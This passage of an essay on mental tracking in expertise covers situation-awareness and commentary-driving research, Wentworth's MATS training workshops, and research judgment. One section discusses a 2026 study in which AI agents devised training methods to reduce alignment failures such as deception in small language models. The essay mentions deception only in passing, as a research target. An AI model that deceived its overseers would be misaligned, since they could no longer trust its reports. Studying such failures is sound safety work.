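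In a 2010 study of piano sight-reading, Elizabeth Meinz and David Hambrick tested more directly whether practice makes up for lower ability. Playing unfamiliar music means keeping the next few notes in mind while playing the current ones. Among 57 pianists, practice accounted for nearly half of the variation in performance. Working memory capacity, which is related to *g* but isn't the same thing, accounted for about another 7%. It helped experienced pianists as much as beginners.

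Later results are mixed. Hambrick and colleagues (2012) asked geologists to work out the structure of buried rock from what they could see at the surface. Spatial ability helped those who knew little geology but made no clear difference to those who knew a lot, as Rustom would predict. A 2016 meta-analysis by Burgoyne and colleagues found that reasoning ability is only weakly related to chess skill, and more weakly among ranked players than unranked ones. That difference may arise because people who find chess hard give up before they get a ranking. Vaci and colleagues (2019) found that more intelligent players gained more from the same amount of practice, which favours Wentworth. But Endsley's review found no support for a link between working memory and SAGAT scores, which is odd if tracking depends on spare capacity.

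None of these studies tested Wentworth's claim. Testing it would mean teaching the same tracking habit to people of differing ability and comparing how much they improved. The evidence is therefore too weak to justify telling anyone not to try. Ability probably helps most with unfamiliar material, and a person of average ability can still start by tracking one thing that comes up every day.

### Learning to track hazards

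Training can improve situation awareness. Walshe, Crowley and colleagues (2019), in *Educational Interventions to Enhance Situation Awareness*, pooled trials with healthcare workers and found that simulation training raised awareness more than other kinds of teaching, with a moderate effect size of 0.61. But they didn't measure how well the trainees looked after patients. Because awareness correlates only weakly with performance, Bakdash and his co-authors warn that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

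Commentary driving is a better test, because researchers can check whether trainees spot more hazards. One of Wentworth's commenters learned it on an advanced driving course. The instructor drove while describing aloud everything they were tracking, such as pedestrians, bends and things that blocked the view, and how it affected their decisions. The pupils then did the same. The commenter found this very effective and felt sure it had made their driving safer.

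Some controlled studies support this. Crundall, Andrews and colleagues trained learner drivers to give a commentary, and their responses to simulated hazards improved (*Commentary training improves responsiveness to hazards in a driving simulator*, 2010). Isler and colleagues had eight young drivers comment on 12 traffic videos, while 16 others watched either the same videos in silence or television commercials. In the test, everyone had to spot and name hazards while using a mouse to keep a moving dot inside a square, which simulated steering.

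Before training, the controls found slightly more of the hazards than the trained group, 76.3% against 73.1%. Afterwards, the trained group found 77.2% and the controls 62.5%. The trained group improved only slightly, but the second set of videos was probably harder, since a group of experienced drivers who took the same training fell from 87.5% to 75.0%. The trained young drivers steered as well as the controls, so they weren't finding more hazards by neglecting the dot. The reaction times are less useful, because the paper gives two different averages for the trained group after training, 7.66 and 6.83 seconds.

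It isn't clear that trainees need to give a commentary themselves. Wetton, Hill and Horswill (2013) found that people who listened to an expert's commentary gained nothing more from also silently producing their own. *Commentary driver training* (Young, Crundall and Chapman, 2017) tested speaking aloud. Participants watched a 30-minute driving video, either with an expert's commentary or with the sound off, and pressed a key whenever they saw a hazard. The key presses gave the control group a task too, whereas controls in many earlier studies had only watched a silent video. Everyone then took three hazard tests. Half of each group gave a spoken commentary during the first two, and everyone was silent in the third.

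Among those who stayed silent, hearing the expert improved accuracy in the first test but not in the later ones. Among those who spoke, people who had heard the expert spotted fewer hazards and responded more slowly than people who hadn't, and a full test of practice didn't fix this. In the third test, the groups did not differ in accuracy or speed. People who had given commentaries earlier looked at the hazards sooner than those who had always been silent, but this didn't help them respond. With about a dozen people or fewer in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest lasting benefit.

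An earlier experiment by the same three researchers had a similar result. Drivers who heard an expert's commentary and then gave their own responded more slowly than drivers who did neither. But talking about the road isn't always harmful. People given only brief instructions in the 2017 study did no worse while giving a commentary, and neither did people in older experiments who named what they were looking at. Imitating an expert's commentary, with its constant predictions, probably uses some of the attention needed to look for hazards.

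This is a problem for learners who want to practise tracking by saying everything aloud. Young and colleagues conclude from the earlier experiment that trainees shouldn't be encouraged to give a commentary while driving on the road without expert supervision. A passenger can practise commentary without putting anyone at risk, and a surgeon or a trial lawyer could practise on recordings.

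## Using the idea to train researchers

In the summer of 2022, around the time the essay appeared, Wentworth mentored at MATS (then SERI MATS), a programme that trains new AI alignment researchers. He used the programme to test his best guesses about how to produce strong researchers. His write-up, *MATS Models* (2022), describes a series of workshops, and he says the skills in all of them involve mental tracking.

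His participants worked in teams of three: a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who helps the others put their ideas into words and then writes them up. The name combines "distiller" and "facilitator", and Wentworth thinks both jobs depend mainly on keeping a mental picture of what someone else is talking about and checking that it still matches theirs.

### An example for every sentence

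To practise Feynman's habit of making up examples, participants pick a random technical paper from a field they don't know and read the abstract. After each sentence, they sketch a concrete example of what they think the paper is about, guessing at unfamiliar terms instead of looking everything up. A partner complains whenever the example is too vague. Wentworth wants the partner to be really annoying about this, because he found that almost nobody complains enough.

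Suppose the first sentence of the abstract describes a study of how roads affect gene flow between amphibian populations. The reader might offer "animals that get cut off from each other". The partner asks which animals, and what cuts them off. The reader tries again with two ponds of 200 frogs each, separated by a road that was built 30 years ago and kills most of the frogs that try to cross.

The next sentence reports a smaller effect in species with long generations, so the reader has to change the frogs' generation time in the example. Raising it from two years to ten cuts the number of generations since the road opened from about 15 to three, which gives the frogs in the two ponds fewer generations to drift apart genetically. This suggests a reason for the finding, which the reader can look for in the rest of the paper.

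The partner, who may know just as little about frogs, can tell whether an example is concrete but not whether it is right. In a follow-up exercise, one person explains an argument they do understand while the other keeps asking for examples.

### From a hunch to a conjecture

In another workshop, one person tries to turn an intuitive argument into a mathematical conjecture, and a facilitator helps to get the idea out of their head. Wentworth illustrates the steps with a party:

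1. **Tell a concrete story.** A host wants ten people in one room on a particular night. If each of them could do 100 different things that evening, there are 100¹⁰ (10²⁰) ways the night could go, and the host wants one of them.
2. **Make a concrete claim.** The host's actions have to fit together. If half the invitations give a different time and place, the party won't work.
3. **Generalise it.** To steer part of the world into a small set of possible states, a system's actions must consistently "point in the same direction".
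4. **Make it formal.** Wentworth uses a probability distribution P′ over the states X in which the party succeeds. Many of the host's actions must then choose outcomes that rank near the top on E[log P′(X)]. Roughly, they must lead to states that are typical of a successful party.
5. **Wiggle it.** Picture the example changing wherever the mathematics leaves something free, and check that the two have the same freedom.

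During the first two steps, the facilitator asks for a physical example whenever the partner says something abstract. In the third, the facilitator has the partner repeat the claim slowly several times and asks what type of thing each part is. An "action" could be sending an invitation, but it is much less clear what a "direction" is, so that part of the claim needs work.

Wiggling can show that a condition is too strict. Suppose the partner had written that all ten invitations must be identical. In the story, the host could phone one guest and email the rest, as long as everyone hears the same time and place.

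The facilitator asks these questions but doesn't answer them, argue or suggest ideas. Wentworth thinks vague intuitions are brittle, and that a listener can easily replace one with a different idea by accident. So while the theorist tracks how an example compares with a formula, the facilitator tracks the theorist's picture. The drawback of not steering is that a facilitator who spots a serious mistake can only hope that a good question will expose it.

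### Guess the runtime, then run the program

Wentworth calls the runtime exercise a "pretty standard" case of mental tracking. Pairs of participants go through a program, estimate how long each major block will take, and then run it to check. They assume that the computer performs a billion cycles a second. The MATS programs did linear algebra on neural networks, but a simpler one shows the method. Suppose it reads 100,000 items, sorts them, and compares every item with every other, at one step per cycle:

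| Block | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the items | 100,000 | 0.0001 seconds |
| Sort them | 100,000 × 17 ≈ 1.7 million | 0.002 seconds |
| Compare all pairs | 100,000 × 100,000 = 10 billion | 10 seconds |

The 17 is roughly how many times one can halve a list of 100,000 before a single item remains. Comparing each pair only once would cut the last figure to 5 seconds, but a Fermi estimate doesn't need that much precision.

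A programmer who has this estimate in mind won't bother to speed up the sorting. They also know that twice as many items will take about 40 seconds, because the number of pairs quadruples. If the program takes ten minutes, the estimate was too low by a factor of 60, and the programmer can learn something about the program by finding out why. Perhaps the items are long pieces of text, so each comparison takes 60 cycles instead of one, or perhaps a bug makes the loop run too often.

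This quick, impartial feedback is a big advantage. Wentworth's workshop on designing fast experiments, by contrast, relied heavily on his personal feedback, and he thought it still needed work.

### What the workshops achieved

The evidence that any of this works is thin. The training took up three weeks of a three-month programme. Wentworth says people reported "pretty high value" from doing each workshop just once, but that he has no idea how often they should repeat them or whether the skills last at all. He mentions no comparison group, so nobody can separate the effect of the exercises from that of having a mentor and two capable teammates. Participants' enthusiasm doesn't show that the exercises worked, since in the evaluation of Applied Cognitive Task Analysis, the trained students felt more confident than the others but did about equally well.

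Even if the workshops worked, tracking may not be the whole reason. In one called "framing", participants look for three examples of, say, a stable equilibrium that don't resemble any they have thought of before. Wentworth says the hardest part of applying mathematics to real life is very often noticing where it applies, and he hopes the exercise builds a template for recognising new cases. Building a template sounds closer to storing patterns, as chess masters do, than to keeping an estimate up to date.

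Wentworth also didn't think three weeks was enough. He estimated that he would need about a year to produce researchers with skills like his own, with much more technical study and practice on notoriously hard problems.

### Judging papers and choosing problems

Tracking also affects how researchers decide what to believe. TurnTrout, another alignment researcher, asked Wentworth for an example of tracking the process behind a claim. Wentworth answered that he keeps a separate guess at what happened in an experiment. As he reads, he asks what else could have made the authors think they saw their result. He also considers whether politics shapes a field's reported findings more than observation does. He writes that the fundamental technique of rational thinking is to apply this to one's own beliefs, by asking what you think you know and how you think you know it.

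A recent alignment paper is good material for practice. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception, in small language models. For seven of these problems, the team also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

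A reader tracking where those scores came from would want to know how many attempts each side had. The humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' score was the best from roughly 150 methods. If all 150 were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the best score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

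Chen and colleagues point out both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison, so a reader can guess from the abstract and then check the guess against the paper's caveats. On all ten problems, the agents' top methods also improved on the original models in a test the agents had never seen. So the methods work, though their lead over the human ideas is probably exaggerated.

Tracking which constraint is holding them up also helps researchers decide what to work on. Wentworth has said that coding an experiment takes him hours to days, while working out which experiment would be useful takes weeks to months. Suppose these take 2 and 30 days. Coding twice as fast would shorten the project from 32 days to 31, while finding the right experiment twice as fast would shorten it to 17.

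At MATS, about 15 people looked for the constraints on alignment as a whole by writing out a "game tree". This was a huge nested list of strategies, how each one fails, how to patch the failure, how the patch fails, and so on. A problem that recurs across branches is probably a bottleneck. Wentworth thinks most newcomers waste years on less valuable problems, and hoped the exercise would spare them this. He enjoyed the chaos, but many participants complained that the document was unmanageable.

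### Should newcomers copy the experts?

In the comments on *What Are You Tracking in Your Head*, Emrik was very sceptical about using expert interviews to learn conceptual alignment research. Emrik argued that the field is young and that its experts each use a particular set of tools, when many others might work too. Even if the experts' tools look best, newcomers may do more good by using different ones to try a neglected approach. Emrik worried about *Einstellung*, psychologists' term for sticking with a familiar method when a better one is available. People who study the experts too closely could end up working on a part of the problem that has already proved very hard.

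Algon, who had recommended the interviews, agreed that in such a field the experts' insights might well not be useful. But he thought the interviews could still help researchers who misunderstand each other. His example was Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, who had struggled to get his views across. This suggested to Algon that some of Yudkowsky's knowledge was tacit, and he wanted someone to try interviewing Yudkowsky this way. A researcher could learn from the interviews what Yudkowsky notices in a proposal and still disagree with him.

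Emrik's objection is much stronger against tracking the most important constraint than against, for example, picturing an example or estimating a runtime. Of these, only tracking the constraint commits a researcher to an approach, because it requires a view of what the problem is. Wentworth notes that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant all arrived by very different paths at essentially the same problem, *ontology identification*, which means finding what in an AI's model of the world corresponds to the things people care about. He takes the agreement as a sign that the problem is a real bottleneck. It is some evidence of that, but three people in a small field may also share a mistaken assumption.

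### Tools that do the tracking

In March 2023, Wentworth considered whether AI tools could speed up alignment research. He was sceptical of most people who planned to build such tools, because they had almost no experience with the hard problems the tools were meant to help with. He compared them to a startup making tools for biologists, and guessed that if none of its founders had done laboratory research, their chance of building something really useful would fall by about a factor of ten.

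If Wentworth were building research tools, he would first look for ways to externalize what strong researchers track in their heads. He expected this to free up working memory, so he could track more things, and to make his thinking much easier to communicate. For example, a tool might display a concrete case next to each equation, or a runtime estimate next to each block of code. Type checkers already do something like this for types.

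A display can't replace every kind of tracking, since people have to look at it at the right moment. When Robert Miles uses a knife, he needs to know where the blade could go without having to look anything up, but mathematicians can usually stop to look at a screen.

Wentworth thought tools could speed up research only so much while most of the important thinking still went through a person. He found a doubling of speed plausible, and perhaps a five- to tenfold gain at best, counting only the steps that hold up progress on the hard problems. One commenter doubted that any single product had ever tripled a researcher's output, and suggested testing such a claim by asking whether the researcher would get more done in three hours a day with the tool or nine hours without it.

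Wentworth made that guess in early 2023, and AI has since taken on much more of the research itself. In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed most of the speed-up to AI assistance. This doesn't test Wentworth's guess, because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The study by Chen and colleagues doesn't test it either, because their agents worked in place of researchers, and on problems that benchmarks already measure.

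### Later uses of the question

One reader of the essay started writing down what they were tracking and was surprised by how much there was, but rarely knew what to do with it. Another imagined a website listing what experts in each field track, but feared the full list would be extremely long.

*Absorbing Your Friends' Powers* (2025), a later post, urges readers to find the most skilled person they know and talk to them more. The first few questions it suggests include what the person is tracking in their head, what their most useful cognitive skill is, and what they have learned from people better than themselves. The post also recommends watching for small choices the person makes without realising, which is sensible because experts leave out so much when they explain themselves. It then suggests asking the friend to name the most skilled person *they* know and, if possible, arrange an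 introduction.

A commenter replied to the post's question about why people don't talk to their most skilled friends more. The commenter said those friends are too busy, and wondered whether offering to help them with their work might free up some time to talk.
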